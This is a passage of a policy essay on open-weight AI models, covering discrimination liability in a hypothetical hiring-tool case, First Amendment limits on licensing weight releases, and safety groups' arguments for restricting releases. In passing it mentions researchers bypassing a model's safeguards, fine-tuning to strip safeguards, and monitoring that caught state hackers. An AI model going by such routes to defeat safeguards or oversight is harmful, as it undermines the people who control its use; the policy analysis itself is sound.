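A hypothetical hiring case is a useful test of these positions. A warehouse company receives 1,000 applications from Black people and 1,000 from white people, and the two groups are equally qualified. The company screens them with a software vendor's tool. The vendor made the tool by downloading an open-weight model and fine-tuning it on the company's past hiring decisions. The tool passes 300 of the white applicants to a recruiter, but only 180 of the Black applicants.

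| Who | What they have | What they could discover |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | One application and one refusal | Almost nothing alone |
| Employer | All the applications and results | The gap, if it records or estimates applicants' race |
| Vendor | The fine-tuned weights and the data used to fine-tune them | The gap, given the same records, and much of its cause |
| Developer of the original model | The original training data | Prejudice in the original model, but nothing about this employer |
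| Outside researcher | The original weights | Prejudice in the original model |

The vendor has little reason to publish its fine-tuned version, so the applicants cannot inspect the tool that rejected them, even though it began as an open-weight model. EPIC's claim that open systems are easier to assess therefore holds for the original model but not necessarily for what a company builds from it.

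Open weights help an auditor who has the vendor's permission to test its model, because the auditor can run the same applications through both the original and the fine-tuned version. If the original passes 30 percent of white applicants and 24 percent of Black applicants, about half of the fine-tuned model's 12-point gap was already in the original, and fine-tuning added the rest. The comparison is rough, since the results also depend on the instructions given to each model. An auditor could do much the same with a closed model through its API, but only while the developer kept that version available.

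Assigning liability is easier in this example than EPIC's trade-off implies. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to use a selection method that disproportionately excludes people of one race, unless the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Under this rule, called disparate impact, applicants must show the racial disparity and identify the practice that caused it, but they don't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. If the employer then justifies the practice, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative.

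The pass rate for Black applicants is 60 percent of the rate for white applicants, below the 80 percent that federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. The employer is responsible for the result whether the vendor started from an open or a closed model. The original developer probably isn't, because Title VII covers employers, their agents, employment agencies and unions, and a company that posts weights online is ordinarily none of these to a warehouse job applicant.

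EPIC asked NTIA whether assessment or liability was the greater hurdle, and the answer seems to vary with the harm. For the applicants, assessment is the greater hurdle, because the closed part of the system keeps them from finding out what happened. For someone whose medical history leaks from copies of a published model, liability may be the greater hurdle.

### Duties on employers and vendors

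The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and its partners wanted to make the people who use AI look for discrimination before they start. Independent third-party auditors, chosen to avoid conflicts of interest, would test a system in conditions like those of its actual use, both before and after it came into service. The coalition thought anyone using the system for a particular purpose should do so only if the benefits outweighed the harms, and should stop if the harms remained too great.

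For hiring, the coalition wanted these duties to fall on the employer and on any vendor that develops or fine-tunes the model for that purpose. In the warehouse example, the vendor could run old applications through the tool and find the gap before it affected anyone. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a similar law, which bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the previous year. An auditor can calculate pass rates from applications and results, without seeing the model's weights.

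This is why the coalition refused a general exemption for open systems. Openness helps an auditor find the cause of a harm, but it does not oblige anyone to look, and a rejected applicant suffers the same injury whether the system is open or closed. The coalition gave another example in which the complaint would be the same for either kind of system. A housing nonprofit, Open Communities, had recently settled a lawsuit against a property management company and related organizations over a chatbot that systematically turned away people with housing vouchers.

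The coalition was less clear about the companies that publish models. It said any duties on them should suit their role and not diminish the benefits of openness, but also that developers and deployers share responsibility for ensuring systems "work and are not biased". A developer cannot test a general model for a warehouse job it doesn't know about, but it could reasonably document the model's training data and the biases its own tests found, which the vendor in the example would need.

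CDT reached a similar conclusion about where to intervene, but for a different reason. It argued that fairness depends on how people combine and use models, and so isn't a property of a model itself. Two models that are each fair can produce unfair results together. Suppose an employer requires applicants to pass two filters, each of which passes half the men and half the women. If both filters pass the same men but different women, half the men and none of the women get through, although neither filter alone favors men.

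The Center for Democracy & Technology cited research showing that fine-tuning and product design can introduce bias even when the developer has suppressed it in the original model. Other researchers had found no correlation between common measures of bias in a model and bias in applications built on it. A developer might therefore test its model thoroughly and publish excellent results, but a warehouse hiring tool built on that model might still discriminate because the vendor trained it on records of unfair hiring.

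The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) thought that robust enforcement of civil-rights law at the point of deployment would be critical, and that measures aimed at foundation models might offer "few, if any, guarantees". Existing law already imposes different duties depending on how a model is used. A lender that relies on a model must explain a refusal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a real estate firm must not steer buyers toward or away from neighborhoods under the Fair Housing Act. CDT made an exception for developers that deploy their own models directly, saying they should take steps to prevent such harms.

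Some companies that publish models agreed, which was in their interest. OSI reported that Databricks wanted regulators to focus on consumer-facing and high-risk uses and put the duties on the deployer. This would move most of the cost of compliance from Databricks to its customers. The warehouse example supports CDT's reasoning, which doesn't depend on the companies' interests.

Enforcement normally starts with a complaint, and a person who has received one polite refusal has no reason to complain. The coalition's audits would partly fix this weakness. CDT recognized that harms would be varied and hard to detect, and argued that this made broader access for researchers more important. But access to the original weights would not reveal what a vendor had done with them. Enforcement and audits would work better together, because audits would produce evidence that enforcers could use. A duty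 to publish the audit results would also have to satisfy the constitutional limits on compelled speech.

In OTI's contribution, Trivedi and Meysenburg wanted a common baseline of rules, so that a vendor could not reduce its duties by switching between closed and open-weight models. They also wanted people to be able to contest automated decisions, which may require some knowledge of a system's methods, criteria, code or data. They thought open systems were generally better for this, though an applicant contesting a decision would need information about the vendor's version of the model, which the openness of the original doesn't provide.

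The Center for Data Innovation, whose supporters included Google, Microsoft and Meta, also wanted equal treatment. According to ITIF, it advised policymakers to "neither penalize nor favor open models over closed models". Its agreement with OTI is narrow, because OTI wanted every developer to meet common requirements for transparency and accountability, while a government could also treat all models equally by requiring nothing of any of them. Equal rules can also affect developers unequally, since a disclosure that takes a large company's legal department a week might stop a university group from publishing.

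### Software liability and the testing safe harbor

Public Knowledge did want different treatment. Garcia and colleagues argued that responsibility should rest with whoever can best prevent the harm. Developers are often in the best position to deal with ingrained bias, but if the developer has documented the bias, the deployer may be better placed because it knows the final use. They argued that any business able to deploy a complex model commercially should have, or get, the means to check that it is lawful. If no developer or deployer could prevent a misuse without crippling a general tool, the government should pursue the person who misused it.

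In the warehouse example, this approach would make liability depend on the developer's documentation. If the developer had warned of prejudice against African American English, the vendor and the employer should have tested for it. If the developer knew of the prejudice and didn't disclose it, it would bear more of the blame. The approach is sensible, but a court would have to establish what each company knew, which again depends on evidence the applicant doesn't have.

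Garcia and colleagues then proposed changing product liability law. A manufacturer of power tools or toys generally cannot escape responsibility for a dangerous defect by printing a disclaimer on the box. For some defects it faces strict liability, meaning an injured customer does not have to prove carelessness. Software companies have mostly avoided these rules, and courts have generally let them disclaim liability in their licenses. Both Microsoft's terms for Windows and the GPL, a widely used open-source license, exclude the usual warranties.

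Garcia and colleagues wanted AI developers to meet a higher standard than other software companies, because AI might crash a car or recommend the wrong medical treatment. Under their proposal, the developer of an open model that passed testing and certification before release would be treated as having met its duty of care, and would face lenient rules like those for ordinary software. Developers of open models could skip certification, but they would then be strictly liable for the reasonably foreseeable harms of their products.

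Public Knowledge presented this as an incentive to publish models. It may be one compared with the heavier duties the group wanted for closed developers, but it's a new burden compared with existing law. A student who now posts a model with a disclaimer would have to pay for certification or accept strict liability. The foreseeable harms of a general-purpose model could include almost anything people do with language. Garcia and colleagues said elsewhere that rules should scale with a developer's resources and commercial status, and the proposal would have to be softened considerably to follow that principle.

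Strict liability also works only against people whom a court can find and who have money, so it threatens a careful nonprofit with an office and a bank account far more than someone who publishes weights under a false name. Trivedi and Meysenburg raised a related concern about open-source security, where volunteers do much of the maintenance. They quoted an argument that volunteers who face extra requirements will at best ignore them and at worst quit. OTI therefore asked the government to develop any software liability rules with the open-source community, as part of the consultation ordered in the White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy.

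The version of a model that causes harm may also differ from the one that was certified. Garcia and colleagues expected periodic review as models evolved, but they did not address whether a certificate would cover copies fine-tuned by others. If it did, the vendor in the example could add any bias it liked and keep the protection. If it didn't, every small adaptation would need a new certificate, and Public Knowledge saw cheap adaptation as the main competitive benefit of open weights. The best reading is probably that the original developer keeps its protection and the vendor has to earn its own protection.

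Garcia and colleagues compared certification to the safety rules for cars and drugs. Those industries test products before sale, but they are poor precedents for the legal protection. The federal car safety law they cited provides that meeting a safety standard does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. Approval by the Food and Drug Administration generally doesn't protect the maker of a brand-name drug from lawsuits over inadequate warnings either. Public Knowledge was asking for more legal protection than either industry has.

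Product liability would do little for the rejected applicant, who is better served by civil-rights law. It developed to compensate people for injuries and damaged property, and courts generally don't allow such claims for purely financial losses like missed wages. A license disclaimer would not stop the applicant from suing, since the applicant never agreed to the license, but it could stop the employer from recovering its own losses from the vendor or the developer. Public Knowledge's proposal is much better suited to the car and the medical diagnosis.

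### Courts and lawmakers since 2024

The most relevant lawsuit is against a vendor, the hiring software company Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, sued it for discrimination. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. In May 2025 Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action, which other rejected applicants could join. Workday denies the allegations, and these rulings did not decide whether it had discriminated.

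The case doesn't depend on whether a model's weights are open. If Lin's reasoning holds, the vendor in the warehouse example could be liable alongside the employer, much as the civil-rights coalition wanted. The same reasoning would not easily apply to the developer of the original model, which did no screening for any employer.

CDT's preferred remedy has become less reliable since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Applicants can still sue on their own under Title VII, so the employer remains liable in principle, but an individual is far less able than an agency to discover a pattern across 2,000 applications. The coalition's independent audits would now matter more than they did in 2024, because they don't depend on a federal agency's willingness to investigate.

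California has moved in the coalition's direction. Since October 2025, state employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, and whether an employer tested for bias can count as evidence in a discrimination case. The rules apply to the use of a system in employment, so they treat open and closed models alike, as OTI had asked. A rejected applicant who sues could obtain these records, but the rules do not require employers to tell applicants that the records exist.

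The European Union has given open-source developers some of the relief that Public Knowledge sought, without requiring certification. Its product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects.

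Meta or Alibaba could not count on this exclusion, since both publish models as part of their business. It is also unclear whether weights released under licenses that restrict use count as open source. The directive wouldn't help the warehouse applicants either. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, and under its preamble discrimination alone does not give rise to liability. In Europe, as in the United States, the applicants would have to rely on discrimination law.

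## The free-speech argument against licensing releases

Civil-rights law and audits apply to a company that uses a model, while a license requirement would apply earlier, to anyone who wants to publish the weights. CDT told NTIA that a license requirement would raise the most serious constitutional questions of any policy under discussion. It argued that courts have treated software code as speech protected by the First Amendment, so publishing a model probably counts as speech too. A rule requiring permission before publication is a prior restraint, the limit on speech that courts distrust most. To defend such a rule, the government would have to show that the harm is real and that the rule would directly reduce it.

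The joint letter to Raimondo made the same point in a footnote. Others in the NTIA docket agreed. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict open models.

### The encryption cases

In the 1990s the US government required a license to export strong encryption software. Posting the code on the internet counted as exporting it, because foreigners could read it there.

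Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him that both needed a license, though it later dropped the claim about the paper. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that requiring a license was an unconstitutional prior restraint. She stressed that the ruling was narrow and wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that nearly everyone who receives encryption code wants to use it, not discuss it.

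The ruling has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999, when it voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then loosened its export rules, and no final appellate ruling followed. CDT noted the withdrawal in a footnote, but its main text quoted the opinion at length without mentioning this and said that appeals courts had "consistently held" code to be expressive.

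Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a license for the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Code also makes computers perform tasks, so the court said that courts should judge limits on it by intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden much more speech than necessary. The government must also show that the harms it cites are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will relieve them directly.

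In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit did not decide whether the rules were constitutional, although CDT said the court had applied this test and found that the government failed it. The government had just amended the rules, so the judges sent the case back to the lower court. They also wrote that national security can outweigh free speech. CDT did describe the burden of proof correctly, and the Sixth Circuit took it from a Supreme Court decision about cable television.

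The third case began after Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program online that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. Film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that bans such tools. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can merit First Amendment protection, including object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. It still upheld an order forbidding Corley to post the program, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. CDT cited the case only on the First Amendment protection of code.

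Of the three appeals rulings, only the withdrawn one struck down a limit on publishing code. The other two support a more modest claim, that code can be speech but that the government may still regulate what code does if it can justify the rule.

### Why courts distrust licenses to publish

A licensing official can stop speech before anyone hears it, so the public may never learn what it missed. Speakers may also censor themselves to stay on good terms with the official. Courts therefore presume that such prior restraints are unconstitutional, even when the government invokes national security. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

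A licensing scheme can survive if it limits the official's power. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required three safeguards:

- the censor must decide within a short, fixed period;
- a court must be able to review the decision promptly;
- the censor must go to court to suppress the film and must prove the case there.

The encryption rules did not meet these requirements. Officials had 90 days to decide, but the limit did not apply if they referred an application to the president. Internal appeals had no firm deadline, and courts could not review the final decision.

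CDT advised NTIA to include clear criteria, time limits and prompt judicial review in any license. It did not mention the third *Freedman* safeguard, which would require the government to prove that a model is dangerous, rather than requiring the developer to prove that it is safe. Some licenses may not need that safeguard. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system that does not depend on the content of speech, such as one for events in parks, needs only adequate standards and access to the courts.

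### From code to weights

CDT's argument is weakest where it moves from code to weights, and CDT gave reasons on both sides. It conceded that weights are not code but more like a huge machine-readable database, which people cannot read directly. This could matter in court, because the judges in the encryption cases relied on programmers' ability to read source code. But a user who runs the weights with the right software receives an enormous range of text or images, and the Supreme Court has recognized a right to receive information. CDT concluded that weights are arguably more expressive than encryption software.

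Law professor Alan Rozenshtein answered CDT and the joint letter a week after comments closed. His *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) compared the source code of a tiny model with its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert cannot read a meaning in the list of numbers. Rozenshtein also quoted legal scholar Orin Kerr's criticism of *Junger*, that everything expresses information about itself. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make selling padlocks speech.

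CDT quoted a passage from *Corley* that is a partial reply. The Second Circuit wrote that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English, though few people could read it. Model weights differ from such a novel because an automated process sets them, rather than an author, and they contain no single text that every reader would decode.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* uses this difference to argue that weights will almost never be anyone's expression, because no person writes or reads them, so they carry no particular message that others would understand. Requiring such a message is too strict. The Supreme Court has said that the First Amendment plainly covers Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse, neither of which has a clear message.

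The better argument for protection is that researchers use weights to communicate. Fletcher's reasoning in *Bernstein* depended on how cryptographers used source code. AI researchers publish weights so that others can check their findings, and other researchers learn from the weights by calculation, though not by reading. Rozenshtein considered the comparison with scientific data and replied that people mainly use weights to run a model. That is true of a chatbot model that a large company gives away, but less true of a small model that a university publishes with its training data to document an experiment. A court could reasonably protect the university's release and not the company's.

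The right to receive information gives CDT's argument only limited support. Rozenshtein agreed that a limit on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models at all, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. But most people use models through an app or a website, and a license for published weights would leave those available. Users would still lose something, because a few companies would then decide which subjects their models discuss. The users' rights argument is therefore weak unless a license would remove material that closed models refuse to provide.

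Another essay in Lawfare goes further than CDT and argues that language models are "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. If so, a court would apply strict scrutiny, under which a rule must be the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The argument would apply only to models trained on speech, not to a DNA model such as Evo.

### What courts have said since 2024

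CDT warned NTIA that pending Supreme Court decisions might change the law. The most important was *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media companies moderate posts. In July 2024, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards.

TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, applies this idea to AI developers, who decide what their models will and won't answer. The idea fits closed models better than open-weight ones. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can undo those choices by fine-tuning the model, so the developer has a much weaker claim to be the editor of the results. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned, in a concurring opinion, whether a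 person has made an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to an AI tool.

The *Moody* majority also made it harder to challenge a whole law at once. A challenger must normally show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A licensing requirement for weights would cover many releases with little expressive purpose, so a developer might do better to challenge the requirement as applied to its own model. It could still challenge the whole scheme, as Bernstein did, if officials had unlimited discretion.

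The next case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), was about a chatbot's output. A mother sued Character Technologies, which runs an app of role-playing chatbots, after her teenage son died. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the lawsuit. Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Florida, accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) notes that the parties settled, leaving the question without a definitive answer. Lyons thinks many chatbot outputs deserve protection.

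One trial judge's provisional view does not bind other courts. But it shows that CDT's argument depends on a model's output being speech, since otherwise a right to receive speech would not protect access to the model. Even the critics in Lawfare agreed that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government. Some protection for outputs therefore seems likely, but it would not automatically extend to the weights. As late as October 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) still called it unclear whether weights are speech.

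### CDT's ranking of policies

CDT ranked the policies available to the government by how serious a constitutional question each one raised, starting with the most serious.

| Policy | CDT's concern | How CDT would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| License before release | It stops speech before publication | Clear criteria, deadlines, quick court review |
| Transparency duties | They compel developers to speak | Ask for uncontroversial facts, from commercial developers, for a regulator instead of the public |
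| Impact assessments and risk management | They may interfere with choices about what a model expresses | Assess what the model does, not the opinions it can produce |
| Rules for particular uses, such as hiring or lending | Little, since the government may forbid discrimination | Work through existing civil-rights law |
| Government purchasing, and prosecution of illegal use or deceptive marketing | Minimal, if any | None needed |

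CDT recognized that if developers had to report to the government before publishing a model, officials could use the reports to press for changes, and a court might treat the requirement as an informal prior restraint. A report made after publication would come too late to serve as a warning. CDT thought a court might accept mandatory reporting before publication as necessary but could not predict the result.

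Later cases suggest that the second and third rows belong closer to the first than CDT thought, at least for some duties. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required online companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and it kept that requirement blocked. The judges objected that companies would have to give opinions on a contested subject. The ruling fits CDT's advice to seek facts rather than judgments about content, but it also suggests that requiring an impact assessment can be legally riskier than requiring a plain disclosure.

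Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has also sued to block a disclosure law, California's AB 2013, which requires AI companies to publish high-level summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it but, according to LawAI, warned that the company had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning on First Amendment grounds. *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, published by Transformer in July 2026, reports that SpaceXAI wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny, while California wants a much more lenient test. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the right test for disclosure laws has been unsettled since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling about notices in pregnancy centers.

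The digital-rights groups have reason to worry about this case. Most of them wanted developers to disclose more, and CDT's wish for better information about risky models depends partly on that disclosure. A broad ruling for SpaceXAI would extend the First Amendment protection that CDT invoked for publishing weights to companies that keep their training data secret.

CDT's claim that purchasing raises little concern holds for ordinary purchasing standards, but not when the government uses its contracts to punish a critic. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for protected speech. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump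 administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that Lin left the government free to choose another supplier. Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* noted that the government might appeal and that the D.C. Circuit, which was hearing a related case, might disagree.

### A hypothetical license

Suppose Congress requires a Commerce Department license to publish the weights of any model that improves novices' performance on biological weapons tasks by more than a set amount. Before measuring this, testers fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, as an attacker would.

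If publishing weights is not speech, a licensing law needs only a rational basis and will almost certainly stand. If it is speech, the court must decide how demanding a test to apply. The government would say that the license depends on what a model enables people to do, as in *Corley*. The developer would reply that the testers grade the model's answers, so the license depends on content. Even if the court agreed with the developer on that point, the developer might still lose. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, even though it applied a demanding test because the ban depended on what people said. A threshold based on a model's ability to write disinformation would be much harder to defend, since much false or misleading speech is lawful.

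The government would then have to show a real harm. It could cite the 2026 finding that language models greatly improve novices' results on biology tasks done at a computer, but the developer could cite the laboratory trial that found no overall improvement. The government would also have to show that the license reduces the harm. That would be easier for the first model to cross the threshold than for the tenth, because by the tenth people might be able to download an equivalent from abroad. Like the test of marginal risk, the constitutional test would have to account for a baseline that rises as other models become available.

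The capability threshold answers one of CDT's complaints, that rules based on the computing power used in training do not track specific dangers. The remaining details would matter a great deal:

| Feature | Version likely to fail | Version with a better chance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Consistent with national security" | A published test score, considered alongside models already available |
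| Deadline | None, or one that officials can extend without limit | 30 days to grant the license or go to court |
| Burden of proof | The developer proves the model safe | The government proves it dangerous |
| Court review | None | A prompt decision by a judge |
| Scope | Weights, code and research papers | Weights only, with access for vetted researchers |

If an agency's silence at the deadline counted as approval, a slow review could allow a dangerous model to be released permanently. Requiring the agency to go to court before the deadline avoids this, as long as the judge can briefly extend the hold.

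The federal government recently restricted access to two AI models through a process with none of the safeguards in the table. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* reports that the company had as little as 90 minutes to comply and regained permission to offer Fable 5 worldwide 19 days later, under criteria the public never saw. The order concerned access to closed models, so it was not a license to publish weights.

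SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* describes a related arrangement that month, under which the government approved early customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 one by one. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reported that the framework behind such decisions was still unpublished. Vagle argued that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sound advice, since clear rules and court review also protect developers from arbitrary officials and the rules from being struck down later.

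### Why CDT could be wrong

Even if courts agreed with CDT that weights are speech, they could still uphold a license. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny. They accepted the government's fear that China might use the app to collect Americans' data, and did not require proof that it had already done so. The law was not a license to publish, and the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow. But a harm can evidently be "real, not merely conjectural" before it has happened, which weakens CDT's objection to speculative risks.

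The usual case against prior restraint is also weaker for open-weight models, because damages cannot retrieve a model that thousands of people have copied. Courts prefer to punish unlawful speech after publication, and CDT likewise ranked liability after publication as safer than a license. Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, though the center also warns that the threat of liability can silence people.

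Judges have considered before that published material can be hard to take back. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend export rules that kept a company from posting files for 3D-printed guns. It did not decide whether the files were speech, but it noted that files posted during the lawsuit would stay online even if the company later lost. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. A restraint is hard to justify once the material is available elsewhere, and the government dropped that case after others published similar information.

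CDT can answer that the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, even though publication could not be undone either. To block a model's release, the government must therefore show that the harm would be grave, as well as that the release is permanent. It cannot show grave harm for most models, but it probably could for one that demonstrably helped untrained people make a biological weapon. CDT's general warning against licensing would give the developer of such a model little help.

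Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar conclusion, though Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organization that wants much tighter control of advanced AI. They argue that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, and that a release license with proper procedures could survive even if weights are protected. They write that the *Bernstein* panel found object code unprotected, when it had left that question open, but their view of licensing does not depend on this reading.

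They were more pessimistic about a rule classifying AI research as secret. Publishing research is much more clearly speech, so the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expected administrative law to be the greater obstacle to a release license. Congress would probably have to give an agency new powers, and the agency's ordinary rulemaking might be too slow to keep up with the models.

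## Safety organizations' case for restricting release

Some other filers wanted something close to the license that worried CDT. One was the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the group asked officials to get better at forecasting when highly capable AI might arrive and to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Forecasting supports the second request because a government that doesn't anticipate a dangerous model has to judge it after the developer has finished it, perhaps days before publication.

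In April 2024, the group published a model bill that would create a federal agency to sort AI systems into tiers of concern. Developers would need a permit from the agency for systems in the upper tiers.

NTIA also quoted filings by the Future of Life Institute, the Transformative Futures Institute and the Future Society. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) made a fuller argument, mostly about people losing control of AI. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) addresses a narrower danger, an engineered pandemic.

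These filers wanted different things. The Future Society feared that overly strict rules would concentrate the market, and the Johns Hopkins center did not ask for any restriction yet. Even MIRI thought that current systems were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe and that openness benefited research on them. But it wanted to set a precedent for later models, under which developers would publish weights only if they could be confident that doing so would not cause significant harm.

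### Acting before a mistake is permanent

Nobody in the docket disputed that publishing model weights is irreversible. The Partnership on AI, which signed the joint letter, said so in its own filing, and CDT conceded it. The safety organizations, unlike the digital-rights groups, concluded from this that the government should act before it has proof.

There is a sound argument for this. A developer who holds back a model can still publish it next year, but a developer who publishes it cannot take it back. Waiting therefore keeps a choice open, and economists call the worth of that choice option value. In rough terms, a delay is worth its cost when

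p × q × H > c

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, q is the chance that the delay would reveal the danger in time, H is the harm from publishing a dangerous model, and c is the benefit the public loses during the delay.

In an example with invented numbers, delaying a model's release by six months loses 6 units of benefit, a dangerous release does 1,000 units of harm, and six months of testing has a 50 percent chance of finding the danger. If p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is 2 percent, the delay is worthwhile because it prevents 10 units of expected harm, but at 1 percent it prevents only 5 units, less than the benefit lost.

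Irreversibility alone therefore supports only a delay, and only for models with some real chance of being dangerous. CDT complained that nobody had measured that chance. But when H is enormous, even a small p is enough to justify a delay, which is why the safety organizations wrote more about pandemics and loss of control than about fraud or spam. Under the formula, a delay achieves nothing if q is zero, so someone has to use the time to run tests.

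Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), argued that the history of open-source software is a poor guide to open-weight models. When a programmer finds a flaw in open software, the maintainers can patch it and most users will install the patch, so openness tends to help defenders. A model's ability to explain how to make a pathogen is a capability rather than a flaw to patch, and someone who wants that ability will not install an update that removes it.

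Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case of harm that has already happened. Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual exploitation, told NTIA that people were already using openly shared models to make such images, including sexual images of real children. Publishers could not recall the models they had already released, although they could improve later versions.

The release of a model can be partly reversed. GitHub, the software hosting site, told NTIA that most files posted online stay obscure unless a platform helps people find them. NTIA observed that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centers, where a takedown request can still have some effect. So the government could make a published model much harder to use at scale, although it could not retrieve every copy. Such restrictions help least with small models and with attackers who need only a few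 answers.

MIRI mentioned two technical remedies then under study. Developers might build models that run only on particular chips, so a leaked copy would be useless elsewhere, or train models to resist fine-tuning on specific dangerous tasks. MIRI thought the second idea promising, but noted that it would make a harmless model safer to publish and would not help with one that already had a dangerous ability.

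### What the developer can no longer see

A company can't monitor how its model is used once users run the weights on their own machines. MIRI noted that a company hosting a model can check users' requests, the model's answers and any fine-tuning, and that other AI systems could do much of this checking to protect users' privacy.

OpenAI told NTIA that it and Microsoft had detected and shut out government-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It wrote that this would have been impossible had the weights been public, because the hackers could have run the models themselves without contacting OpenAI. CDT cited the same investigation as evidence that AI had given hackers no new techniques. Both points can be true, because OpenAI's ability to shut the hackers out didn't depend on how much the models had helped them.

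OpenAI also has a commercial reason to prefer closed models. According to OSI's summary of its filing, the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, warned NTIA about general claims of risk made by companies that want protection from competition. OpenAI's commercial interest is a good reason to check its argument, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives, because no one can use logs they have lost access to.

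A more serious weakness comes from the safety side's own evidence. MIRI acknowledged that getting around a closed model's safeguards might well be easier than preventing people from doing so. It also listed leaks. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta was using structured access, the compromise that many safety organizations recommend. The leak probably means that vetted researchers should work on the developer's machines instead of receiving the weights. MIRI asked for something like this, with government support for access to the internals of powerful models that would not let the weights spread.

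The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown told NTIA that academic labs make most biological design tools, the specialized models that scientists use to design proteins and DNA. It said many of these labs lack the time, funds and infrastructure to offer access through an API instead of publishing weights. A rule against publishing weights could therefore keep them from sharing their tools at all.

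### Capability that tests can miss

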